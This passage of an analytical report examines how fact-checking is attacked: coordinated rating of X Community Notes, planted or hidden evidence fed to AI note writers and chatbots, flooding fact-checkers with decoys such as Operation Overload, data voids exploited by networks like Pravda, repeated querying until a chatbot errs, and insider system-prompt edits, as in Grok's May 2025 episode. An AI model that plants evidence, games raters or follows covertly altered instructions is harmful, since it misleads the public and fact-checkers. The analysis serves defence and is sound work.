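| Notes with a score below | Fewer than ten ratings enough, accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | The same, accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated Not Helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
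| 0.40 (all unpublished) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure, that attackers could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold, assumes accounts with more extreme positions than the simulated attackers achieved. At the positions they reached, the figure is 7.0%. "Lower-quality" means only that a note scored below the median. Attackers could not get clearly rejected notes over the threshold with so few ratings, so the attack works better for a misleading note that sounds reasonable than for an obvious lie.

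The analysis also found a flaw in the scoring. If all the raters so far sit close together on one side and like a note, a Not Helpful rating from someone further out on that side can raise the note's score, because the new rating tilts the line and makes it higher at the neutral point. Exploiting this is rarely the attacker's best move.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs $30.50, which covers ten phone numbers at $3 a month each and ten ratings at five cents of labour each. This excludes the ratings that establish the accounts' identities, which would add $50 if each account needed a hundred at the same rate. The accounts must also be at least six months old. Still, even a campaign with a small budget could afford these costs.

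The calculation covers only the core formula. X also looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both checks make it risky to reuse the ten accounts, so a long campaign would cost more than the estimate suggests. The requirement that a note have at least four Helpful ratings from each side does little to prevent the attack, because the fake accounts already come from both sides. The calculation also leaves out the ratings a bad note gets after publication, when it attracts attention and honest people rate it down.

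### The sampling filter

The attack works because anyone can choose which notes to rate. In response, X now scores each note twice, once using all its ratings and once using only the ratings X requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, the note does not get Helpful status.

Fake accounts can still rate any note they like, but they cannot choose to be included in a random sample of raters. If X invited a random 1% of contributors to rate a note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts to have the same weight in the sample, raising the cost of the attack from $30.50 to roughly $3,000. The 1% is an illustration, and the estimate comes from the cost model, not from attacks on the running filter.

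As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the filter can only hold notes back, so it would not restore a good note that coordinated raters had pushed below the threshold. Laprevotte's figures suggest that suppressing notes this way is the easier attack. The filter also needs enough solicited ratings to compare. Laprevotte required at least three such ratings to check a note, and in one group of 11,498 notes that X had not published, only 635 had that many.

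Changing the formula involves a similar trade-off. Laprevotte proposes also publishing a note when its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. In his test, this cut the share of notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, but raised the share that five such accounts could promote from 4.0% to 17.7%. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, would instead give more weight to raters whose past ratings followed note quality after accounting for viewpoint. The current formula treats newcomers as politically neutral, and approval from neutral raters helps a note most. In tests that added fake ratings to real data, coordinated attacks moved scores much less with their change. A patient attacker might still get around it. The fake accounts in *Gaming Consensus*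 build their identities by rating notes much as a careful partisan would, which could earn them extra weight.

### AI note writers

AI systems now write most of the notes that X displays. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's own Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones in June 2026. DiResta found that by September, Community Writer's six accounts were writing 55% of all Helpful notes and more than 90% of the notes from AI writers.

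People still rate AI-written notes, and they do not readily approve them. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes a field test in which raters found 13.07% of one AI writer's notes Helpful, compared with 18.02% of human notes. They also rated fewer of the AI notes Not Helpful (1.12% against 4.13%), but the comparison is uncertain because the AI notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. An attacker who plants evidence for an AI writer therefore still has to get the resulting note past human raters or manipulate the ratings as well.

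Manipulating the evidence is more attractive now than when thousands of volunteers each did their own searching. One system writes more than half of the displayed notes, so a page that misleads it could shape notes on many posts. The Community Writer searches the web and X, and the prompt for one of its two models includes the sources that users suggest most often when they request a note, which are links to X posts that anyone can write. Because many government websites block bots, DiResta's own AI note writer often has to wait for a journalist, fact-checker or aggregator to repeat what an election official has already said. A forger would find it easier to imitate an aggregator than a county election office.

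The Community Writer checks its drafts before proposing them. For posts with pictures or video, one check compares the post with screenshots of the sources. Other checks predict whether raters will like the note or look for similarities to notes that recently failed. A forged page that supports the note and reads well could pass all of these. Hiding evidence may be even easier, since the system may not propose a note when it finds too little to cite, which leaves raters nothing to rate. Miller and colleagues measured the system's speed, output and approval by raters, but not its resistance to planted pages.

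The Community Writer may also make suppression by rating easier. To save volunteers' time, it deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail. It checks every minute and can act on as few as three ratings if its prediction is confident enough. The code for training the deletion model is public. Three or four hostile accounts that reached a new note quickly, with positions spread across the viewpoint scale, might cause the software to withdraw a good note before most raters had seen it. This possibility follows from the design, and nobody has reported such an attack. It would need fewer accounts than the attack Truong and colleagues simulated, and nobody would see a published note disappear.

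## Misleading and overloading human fact-checkers through their tools

An AI note writer on X drafts a whole correction, and people only rate it. Professional fact-checkers give software smaller jobs, such as finding claims or searching long documents, and decide the verdict themselves, so there is often no machine verdict for an attacker to change. In Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), members of its AI team write that they use language models to work out who is claiming what in an article. They never ask a model whether a claim is true, because they think no model can answer that reliably. An attacker therefore has to influence what fact-checkers see, what they miss or how they spend their time.

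### A fact-checker's working day

At Full Fact, one person follows politicians through the morning's broadcast interviews, and colleagues take turns going through newspapers, websites and social media. Software covers far more material, turning speech into text, splitting everything into sentences and processing about a third of a million of them on a typical weekday. A classifier discards sentences that nobody can check, such as predictions, which cuts the total from hundreds of thousands to tens of thousands. Other models label each claim's topic and speaker and score how likely it is to be worth a fact-checker's time. The highest-scoring claims appear under topic headings each morning.

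People then choose which claims to check. Full Fact (2025) says it favours claims that reach many people, keep coming back or could do harm. *Misinformation as a harm* (2023), based on interviews with 23 fact-checkers around the world, found that assessing harm is central to how they set priorities. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024) describes the choice as subjective and even personal, so fact-checkers won't always agree.

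Software now helps with this judgement as well. In *The UK’s fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections*, Nyariki (2025) reports that Full Fact's system estimates a claim's harm from how wrong it is, how believable it sounds and how likely people are to act on it. The method builds on work by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, founder of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check.

In *Fact-checking what matters*, Cunliffe-Jones (2026) describes a model for predicting whether a claim will lead to harm, which asks three questions in turn. Would the claim give people who believed it a substantively false understanding? Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm? Do those people have the means and motivation to act? The number of believers needed depends on the harm. One believer was enough for the attack on the Washington pizza restaurant, while a damaging consumer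 boycott needs thousands. Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024. Cunliffe-Jones says researchers still have to test how consistently people apply it and whether its predictions match what later happens.

Another tool compares new statements with claims that Full Fact has recently checked. An early version compared only the overall meaning of sentences and often confused different people or places, so the team added a component that recognises names. Matching saves a lot of work because people repeat false claims. Full Fact has seen well over 50 instances of people confusing the number of patients on health service waiting lists with the number of cases. When that happens again, a fact-checker can ask for a correction without repeating the research.

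Fact-checkers do most of the research on a new claim themselves. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents. The interviewees looked for primary sources such as court documents, official statistics and original footage, and asked officials or academics when no document settled the matter. They used software for narrow tasks, such as working out where a photograph was taken or extracting facts from a large file. Six described bad experiences using chatbots to find evidence.

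Full Fact's staff write the articles themselves, and colleagues review and edit them. At one Polish organisation in the interviews, the whole team must agree before an article is published. Some interviewees used chatbots to polish or summarise their text.

Fact-checking tools can save hours of work. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports survey answers from 15 organisations that used them in Arabic. Before the trial, only one said that monitoring usually took less than an hour a day. Afterwards, eight could extract claims from speeches and interviews in under an hour, and seven could check speeches live for the first time. All the organisations lost access in 2025, after Google cut its funding, and had to return to slower manual work. An attacker who disabled the software could cause the same loss until it was restored.

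### What fact-checkers want from their tools

The fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to see which sources a tool had used, which passages mattered and how those passages led to its conclusion. They also wanted to know its search terms and where it had searched, because they publish enough detail for readers to repeat a check.

The fact-checkers were not satisfied with a confidence score alone. One asked what the difference between 65 and 74 was supposed to mean. Another said that a score of 70% would be useful if the tool gave the reason for the uncertainty, for example that the scientist behind a report had often had papers retracted.

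These requests would also help against attacks. A list of the tool's searches lets a fact-checker notice that the tool never looked at a regulator's website, which a list of the documents it found would not reveal.

Interviewees cared much less about explanations for the tools that find claims, and most did not want to know how these tools worked. They saw mistakes by these tools as minor because they had several tools and other ways of finding claims. That view is reasonable for accidental errors, but it leaves fact-checkers vulnerable to deliberate attacks, because when the software misses a claim, there is no output for anyone to examine.

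### What the attacker can change

A Nigerian journalist in the study had worked out that Full Fact's live-debate tool tends to pick up sentences that contain figures or words such as "highest", "lowest" or "best". An attacker could work this out too. The company in the tap water example might say that local families have nothing to worry about, rather than that its lead levels are the lowest in the county. This wording reassures people just as well but has no figure or superlative. Nobody has tested whether this would keep a claim out of the queue.

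Spoken claims can also escape detection. The same journalist found that most AI tools did not understand African accents, so a falsehood on local radio might never become usable text. By early 2025 more than 40 organisations in 30 countries used Full Fact's software every day, so a blind spot in its classifier could affect many of them at once. Newsrooms can still learn of missed claims through reader tips and human monitoring.

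If the claim does enter the queue, the attacker can camouflage the evidence. Suppose the company publishes its worst lead reading as a blurred scan in a 600-page file. A fact-checker uploads the file to a chatbot, asks about lead and gets only the good readings. The fact-checker could phone the laboratory about the missing test, but can't tell from the chatbot's answer that it exists. Three of the ten interviewees had abandoned claims because they could not find enough information. Others would publish a verdict of "unproven", which also suits the company.

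Planting a source is riskier for the attacker because it gives the fact-checker something to inspect. An American journalist described clicking through to every source to check that it contained what the AI had attributed to it. This check catches invented quotations, but it would miss a forged laboratory report that the tool had quoted accurately. To catch the forgery, the fact-checker has to ask who produced the report and whether the laboratory recognises it. Many professionals ask such questions. A Polish editor in the study described checking a report's methods, its dates and any controversy about it.

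Abdelnabi and Fritz also list denial of service among the dangers that remain when people supervise the software. An attacker can cause it by sending fact-checkers more claims than they can handle, without tampering with a model or a document.

### Flooding the queue

Suppose that a network of fact-checkers can do 40 checks a day. It receives 200 claims, 20 of them harmful, and picks at random. The expected number of harmful claims checked is

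40 × 20 / 200 = 4

An attacker now submits 200 decoys, false but trivial stories that nobody would otherwise need to check:

40 × 20 / 400 = 2

The network still completes 40 checks, and all its verdicts may be correct, but it checks half as many harmful claims. The chance that it checks no harmful claims on a given day rises from about 1% to about 12%.

Real fact-checkers don't choose at random, and better selection can make decoys either harmless or much more damaging. The table compares four versions of the example.

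| How the network chooses | Harmful claims checked, no decoys | Harmful claims checked, 200 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 2 |
| At random, after staff discard 90% of the decoys | 4 | 3.3 |
| By a perfect harm score that gives decoys low marks | 20 | 20 |
| By the same score, when decoys look as harmful as the real threats | 20 | 3.6 |

The second row assumes that staff spend a minute on each decoy and an hour on each full check. Looking at 200 decoys then takes 200 minutes, enough time for a little over three full checks. This removes most of the damage.

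In the last row, 220 claims tie for the top score, and there are only 40 places. The network loses more than 16 useful checks, compared with two under random selection, so an attacker gains more from imitating a harmful claim when the ranking is accurate. The perfect score is an idealisation, but attackers could try to imitate the features that real tools use. Cunliffe-Jones recommends using online reactions to help judge how many people believe a claim, but bots can fake those reactions.

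### Operation Overload

The best-documented attempt to flood fact-checkers is Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that sent newsrooms fabricated stories to verify. For its first report, in June 2024, CheckFirst collected 221 of these emails from 20 organisations. The oldest dated from August 2023. The senders posed as concerned citizens, used Gmail accounts and wrote subject lines such as "Please check".

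A story usually began on Russian-language Telegram channels and moved to pro-Kremlin websites. Accounts on X then tagged newsrooms, and an email with links followed. The operators often told one story through several formats, such as a fake news video, a screenshot and a photograph of graffiti, which made it seem to be spreading on its own.

The evidence for coordination is strong. Different organisations received identical emails linking to the same few Telegram channels. The emails arrived on weekdays and stopped for the main Western bank holidays, a pattern that would be unusual among unconnected members of the public.

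The evidence for the operators' aims is less direct. In February 2024 a journalist at the German newsroom CORRECTIV sent one sender an assessment of the stories. The sender replied that they trusted the assessment and asked whether as many people as possible could see CORRECTIV's work. CheckFirst takes this as proof that the operators wanted publicity even from a debunk. The reply fits that explanation, but a sincere reader might have written the same thing. CheckFirst's list of goals also includes distraction and using half-favourable verdicts, such as "partially true", to make a false story look credible. It inferred these goals from the campaign's behaviour, and no internal plan has come to light.

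The campaign continued after it was exposed. Atanasova, Lesplingart and Kuster (2024), in *Operation Overload Activity Update September 2024*, described how its output and techniques had changed since June 2024. In its third report, in June 2025, CheckFirst counted more than 700 further emails and nearly 600 fakes since September 2024, many of them made or altered with AI.

Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* gives a much larger estimate from the researchers, of up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients over the same period. That is close to 700 emails multiplied by 240 recipients, so the researchers probably assumed that every recipient got every email. On that assumption, each newsroom received three or four a working day. Investigating each one might take up most of a team's time, though a team that recognised them would lose a few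 minutes.

Nobody has measured how much useful work the campaign displaced. CheckFirst found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news organisations on about 50 of the fakes, and noted that fact-checkers often duplicated one another's efforts. These findings show that the fakes attracted attention, but not which other claims fact-checkers and journalists would have checked, or whether anyone was harmed because a claim went unchecked.

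Accounts from southeastern Europe suggest that the campaign's emails wasted fact-checkers' time, but less of it once they recognised the pattern. In SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, a Croatian fact-checker recalls that her team at first took the emails for genuine enquiries. A colleague in Montenegro regretted every wasted minute, although the emails did not disrupt the newsroom as a whole. Fact-checkers warned one another and learned to ignore the messages. These accounts come from only a few interviews, with people who already knew about the campaign.

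The effect on the public also looks small, at least in 2025. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, examined roughly 300 accounts that were active on X, Bluesky and TikTok between April and June (*Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics*, 2025). X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, and the other two platforms had removed more than 90%. ISD found no substantial engagement from real users on the posts that remained.

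CheckFirst had described the campaign's impact as significant a year earlier. That is compatible with ISD's judgement, because ISD measured reactions on social media, while much of CheckFirst's evidence concerns the work of fact-checkers, who can spend hours on a fake that no ordinary user sees.

A newsroom that reports on a fake can also give it an audience. ISD therefore recommends writing about the operation only if a story gains real engagement, the tactics change or a large dataset reveals something useful. CheckFirst asks journalists who do report on a fake to explain the campaign behind it.

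The operators wrote to people, and none of these reports shows them trying to manipulate claim-finding software. But a story that appears in many places and formats also has signs of reach and repetition that could lead such software to rank it higher, and ISD found two apparent bot networks reposting the material on X.

### Do professionals catch their tools' mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users in studies of aviation and monitoring tasks overlooked problems that a system failed to flag and followed its wrong advice. Those systems did not use AI, but the report also cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

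A newsroom fact-checker might publish a wrong answer from a tool, or might never look for a claim that the tool left out. Human review is much better suited to catching the wrong answer than the omission, because the reviewer can see the answer and question it.

Direct evidence about journalists is limited. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) studied journalists who made news reels with an AI tool. The tool caused 11 of the 15 major problems in the reels and 15 of the 19 minor ones. The most common major problem was a tone that was too positive for the story, and some reels contained awkward phrases that a writer would normally remove. Both student and professional journalists left errors in the reels.

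That is a reason for concern about work under deadline, but it is not an error rate for fact-checking, because the task was to turn existing journalism into another format and the counts leave out any mistakes that the journalists caught and fixed.

Other studies suggest that journalists can be critical when asked to be. Warren and colleagues cite an evaluation in which professionals judged that one tool had classified only 59% of claims correctly and that 58% of the evidence sentences it found were relevant. They also cite an experiment in which written explanations from a disinformation detector helped laypeople, but not journalists, recognise false information. Neither result shows how often journalists would accept a wrong verdict in their everyday work.

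The best evidence on what a tool should display comes from people who were not recruited as professional fact-checkers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several versions of a fact-verification assistant on cases where the model was relatively unsure. Some versions helped raters most when the model was right and harmed them most when it was wrong, with no overall gain. Raters did better when shown only search results and selected evidence. They were right 79.3% of the time when the model's own judgement was correct, compared with 71.3% for the baseline, and the evidence did not make them less accurate when the model was wrong.

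The researchers suggest that the evidence may have been sound even when the model drew the wrong conclusion from it, so raters could still reach the right answer by themselves. This would not hold against an attacker who plants documents, because the attack corrupts the evidence the raters relied on.

Warren and colleagues' later experiment on laypeople has the same limit. Participants did not rely more on wrong advice when explanations pointed to specific evidence than when there was no explanation. But the researchers warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive.

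There is some evidence that professionals can also be misled by what a tool ranks low, even when nobody gives them a false verdict. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Machill and Beiler, which found that relying too much on biased search rankings had biased published journalism.

The usual safeguard is to have several people review each article. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 0.8% get past all three. But if all three are convinced by the same forged laboratory report, the figure could be close to 20%. Additional reviewers help much more if one of them phones the laboratory instead of rereading the report. Using several tools has the same weakness. Half of the interviewees compared results from different AI tools, for example to judge whether a video was fake, but a forger can test a video on the same public detectors before releasing it.

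Unlike the laypeople in these experiments, professional fact-checkers know their subjects, can contact sources and must answer for what they publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, so fact-checkers may well resist it better than most people. None of the experiments gave professional fact-checkers a deliberately manipulated tool, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

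### When other systems reuse a published mistake

A wrong verdict that gets past a newsroom's editors is more useful to the attacker than the forged document behind it, because it carries the newsroom's name. Software may also spread it automatically. Full Fact describes each of its articles in ClaimReview, a standard markup that lets search engines and other services read the claim and the verdict. Google's database of fact-checks held more than 130,000 entries, and people saw them over 4 billion times in Google Search in 2019. That figure is old, but it gives an idea of how widely verdicts can spread beyond the sites that publish them.

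A social media platform's matching software could copy the mistaken verdict to thousands of similar posts, wrongly flagging each one even though a professional had reviewed the original article.

In newsrooms, claim matching would create more work from the same error. Suppose the forged laboratory report leads a fact-checker to rate the residents' warning about their water false. Each time a councillor or a newspaper repeats the warning, the software alerts the newsroom, which asks for a correction. The tool matches the statements correctly but doesn't recheck the earlier verdict.

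Automated fact-checkers may also reuse a mistaken human fact-check. *Attacks by Content* recommends that AI agents consult databases of earlier fact-checks to protect themselves from false information. The advice makes sense because misleading claims often recur and an existing check is usually very good evidence. However, an attacker who deceives one respected organisation could plant evidence in many systems without altering any of their document collections.

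Repetition then makes the error look better supported. A platform's label, an AI agent's answer and a second newsroom's summary might all appear to confirm that the warning is false, although all three depend on one article. The fact-checkers' preference for primary sources offers some protection, because a second newsroom could discover the forgery if it asked for the laboratory's records instead of citing the first newsroom's verdict.

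Correcting the original article may not be enough, because every service that copied the verdict also has to detect the change, update its own record and remove labels it has already applied. The residents could persuade the newsroom to correct its verdict and still find that an AI agent using an older copy calls their warning false.

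## Manipulating systems that answer the public and point to evidence

A system that points the public to evidence relies on its users to notice a manipulated result, even when it gives them almost nothing to check. A professional who doubts a laboratory report can phone the laboratory, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour has no such contacts and no colleagues to review the answer.

### Sources, summaries and verdicts

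A system that points the public to evidence can show sources, summarise them or give a verdict. Suppose a resident sees a warning about lead in the town's water and looks it up. A search engine returns a list of pages, and the resident has to open them and decide which to trust. An AI summary combines several pages into a paragraph, so the software selects which statements to repeat. A chatbot that says the warning is false has also weighed those statements against one another.

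When a system gives a summary or verdict instead of a list of links, the resident may never see the water company's planted page. The page therefore mainly has to influence the model's output, rather than look trustworthy to the resident. Even a site that no local person would believe can still mislead the resident if the model repeats its figures in neutral prose.

In all three cases, companies often leave the final check to the reader. Microsoft, for example, responded to criticism of its AI summaries by encouraging users to check the sources. This advice helps only if the answer identifies its sources. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of Grok's answers to verification requests on X named or linked to a source, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. Linked pages may also fail to support the answer. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines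 at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, cites research showing that the linked pages did not support about 11% of the factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

The test in that headline compared all three kinds of output. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported on the test, in which NPR put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The questions were based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled.

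The chatbots rejected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. They left it completely unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. The first page of search results failed in 18 of 120 cases, or 15%. AI summaries above the results rejected most of the false stories but failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and were mostly wrong.

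The gap between chatbots and links is less certain than it appears from these figures. A page of links failed only if every relevant link was false, so a page with one good link and several bad ones passed, although a reader might well click a bad one. Google objected that the questions were unusual and that many supposed failures gave useful context. A bigger limitation is that every question rested on a falsehood. A chatbot that rejected everything would have got a perfect score, so the test doesn't measure whether a system wrongly refutes true claims.

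### Grok and Perplexity as public fact-checkers

On X, anyone can tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok answers publicly in the thread, typically within a few minutes. Perplexity runs a similar account.

The main figures on this practice come from a preprint by Renault, Mosleh and colleagues, *Fact-checking using AI*. According to Wack and Warren, its September 2026 version counts 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to the two accounts between February and September 2025, or more than 6,000 a day. An earlier version, *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841, so the total depends somewhat on the method. The requests continued in 2026. Wack and Warren's 10% sample from January and February of that year contained 47,899 requests to Grok that used one of four stock phrases, such as "is this true", which implies about 8,000 a day for those phrases alone.

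Renault and colleagues also had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (57.9% versus 59.3% of the time). But when experts disagree this often, agreement with them is a poor test of accuracy. The sample is also small, so Grok's figure could be off by about seven points either way. In the earlier version, which used 100 posts, the gap was wider, with agreement rates of 54.5% for Grok's account and 57.7% for Perplexity's, compared with 64.0% among the fact-checkers.

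Most of Grok's answers reach very few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected 169,137 replies from the first three months after Grok's launch on X. The median reply was displayed 44 times and got no likes, reposts or replies. The rare answer under a viral post can be seen far more often, though, and an attacker can reach more people by republishing an answer as a screenshot elsewhere, where these counts don't include the views.

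About 77% of the users in that sample appeared only once. Bobek and colleagues conclude that many people try Grok but few use it intensively. The sample covered only part of Grok's activity, so many of those users may have asked again outside it. Anyone who asked only once had little chance to learn how often Grok is wrong.

An attacker can also find plenty of true claims to discredit. Grok rated 51.4% of posts true among those that somebody had questioned and on which it gave a clear verdict. Professional fact-checkers rarely publish verdicts of "true", and X does not display Community Notes that confirm a post. A chatbot may therefore be the only checker that can reassure someone who doubts an accurate post.

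### Filling topics that have few sources

The laboratory attacks worked best on claims that genuine evidence could not settle. The equivalent on the web is a data void, a topic on which a search finds little reliable material. Five planted pages make up about 0.5% of the total when added to 1,000 relevant pages, but 71% when added to two.

Few sources cover lead in one town's water, so the topic is already close to a data void. The company could leave residents with even fewer independent sources by inventing a name for its treatment process and using it in every press release. Residents who searched for that name would find only the company's pages.

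Breaking news creates temporary gaps in reliable information. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in June 2025, when Israel and Iran went to war and a gunman shot two Minnesota lawmakers. The chatbots repeated false claims 28.49% of the time and gave no answer another 11.51% of the time. NewsGuard noted that reliable information was often scarce or arrived after the false claims.

Fact-checks seem to help models reject false stories. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others on false stories with little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of those that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others, so they failed more than three times as often without a fact-check. Some of that difference may arise because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other outlets are also more likely to cover.

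Local elections are another thinly covered subject. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard examined 168 answers from seven chatbots and found that 48.2% cited at least one political site made to look like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified a site as partisan. Citing a partisan site doesn't make an answer false, and NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells reliability labels that would address the problem. Still, readers who don't recognise the names can't easily tell these sites from real local papers.

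Some publishers appear to be writing for chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank that published a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. An advertising firm created it, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The Guardian called the project an attempt to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. The money and the speed are good evidence of intent, but they don't show that any chatbot changed an answer.

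### Does the Pravda network target chatbots?

Researchers disagree on the same question of intent and effect for the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, which is one reason to suspect that their operators write for search engines and AI models.

NewsGuard has made the strongest case for deliberate targeting. In March 2025 it tested ten chatbots on false stories the network had spread and reported that they repeated the stories about a third of the time. Its August 2025 audit covered false claims more generally. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* relays NewsGuard's explanation that chatbots now draw on live web search results, which Russian operations and others sometimes seed on purpose.

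In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda sites because they find little reliable coverage of a subject, and that the network's volume has not changed how models answer in general. In their small test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites.

The two tests used different questions and chatbots, so the difference between a third and a twentieth doesn't show which explanation is right. The explanations are also compatible. A network that publishes on thousands of subjects will end up as almost the only source on some of them, whether or not its operators planned it. The operators could also deliberately look for subjects that few others cover. To show that they did, researchers would need evidence of their plans, or publishing that tracks gaps in coverage more closely than chance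 would explain.

A wrong answer misleads people equally in either case, but the dispute matters for predicting which subjects are at risk. If gaps are the main cause, the network threatens obscure subjects and has little effect on well-covered ones, however many articles it publishes.

### Asking until the system gets it wrong

Without changing any web content, an attacker can also question the system repeatedly until it makes a mistake, then publish that answer as an endorsement, as in Yajima and colleagues' scenario about an artificial earthquake.

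The calculation is the same as for rewordings that slip past a flagger. With an error rate of p and n independent attempts, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a system that wrongly calls this rumour true 2% of the time, 100 attempts give

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An attacker needs 35 attempts to have a better than even chance of succeeding. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts raise it to 63%.

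Real attempts are not fully independent. A 2% error rate could mean that a system always errs on two questions in a hundred and never on the rest, in which case repeating one question achieves nothing. Real systems fall somewhere between this and full independence. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The answers were mostly reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases. Fast-moving events seem to produce more inconsistency. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), based on about 130,000 posts, found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers about the fighting.

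Attackers can vary their attempts by changing the wording or switching to another system. *@Grok Is This True?* found that Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts, one true and the other false, on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated. For those posts, anyone could have obtained whichever verdict they wanted by asking both systems.

The published answer misleads because readers don't see the failed attempts. Suppose a chatbot says "true" for 80% of true claims and 2% of false ones, and a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true. One honest query that comes back "true" should raise that estimate to about 98%:

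0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.98

Now suppose that the person sharing the answer was prepared to ask 100 times and publish the first "true". A true claim would almost certainly get one, and a false claim would get one 87% of the time, so the reader's estimate should barely move:

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.87) ≈ 0.53

Both readers see the same screenshot. Most tests measure the system's accuracy on a single question, which is therefore little help in judging how far to trust an answer that somebody else chose to share.

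Forging a screenshot would take less effort than getting a genuine answer from Grok, but a sceptical reader can check a genuine answer on Grok's own account or by following a link to the conversation. Asking 100 times in public would leave around 98 unfavourable answers visible, so an attacker would do better to practise in a private chat and post only the wording that worked.

### Changing the instructions from inside

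An insider can alter the verifier itself, which outsiders usually cannot reach. A chatbot's operator gives it a system prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies every conversation and that users normally don't see. An employee who can edit the prompt can manipulate verdicts without planting a page or getting it to rank in search results. For instance, an instruction to distrust a certain newspaper would affect the verdict on every claim that depends on that newspaper's reporting, for every user.

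Something like this happened to Grok in May 2025, when it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when nobody had asked about it. xAI, the company behind Grok, blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to a report by the news agency AFP carried by SpaceDaily. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told AFP that she was especially concerned about how Grok handled very sensitive subjects after receiving instructions to give pre-authorised answers.

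xAI's explanation establishes that somebody changed Grok, but it comes from an interested party and leaves the motive unclear. Grok's own testimony is worth even less. When the AI expert David Caswell asked who might have modified its system prompt, Grok named Elon Musk, xAI's owner, as the most likely culprit. A chatbot's answer to such a question is a guess based on what people have written, because it can't remember who edited its instructions.

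People noticed the change because Grok brought up the subject in unrelated conversations. A more careful insider would write an instruction that applied only to questions about one company or politician and changed only which sources the model prioritized. The answers would still look relevant and well sourced. To detect this, outsiders would have to compare many answers from before and after the change, and even then a new model or different search results could explain a shift.

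An October 2026 study of voting advice shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a skewed answer. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Convovo and Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University, tested Grok on nearly 500 American races. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of them, relying partly on conservative sources. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, which suggests that its searches and sources strongly influenced its recommendations. The researchers also found instructions hidden from the user in some requests. Operators add such instructions for many ordinary reasons, so their presence doesn't prove that anyone meant to favour a party. Recommending a candidate is also a different task from judging a factual claim.

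A change affects readers the same way whether it came from a rogue employee or the owner, but its source affects who can correct it. A company has good reason to undo an unauthorised edit once it finds one, while its staff may be unwilling or unable to reverse an instruction from the owner.

### Ordinary error or manipulation?

Chatbots make so many mistakes without any attacker that a wrong answer is weak evidence of an attack. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) describes a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by factual errors at 20%.

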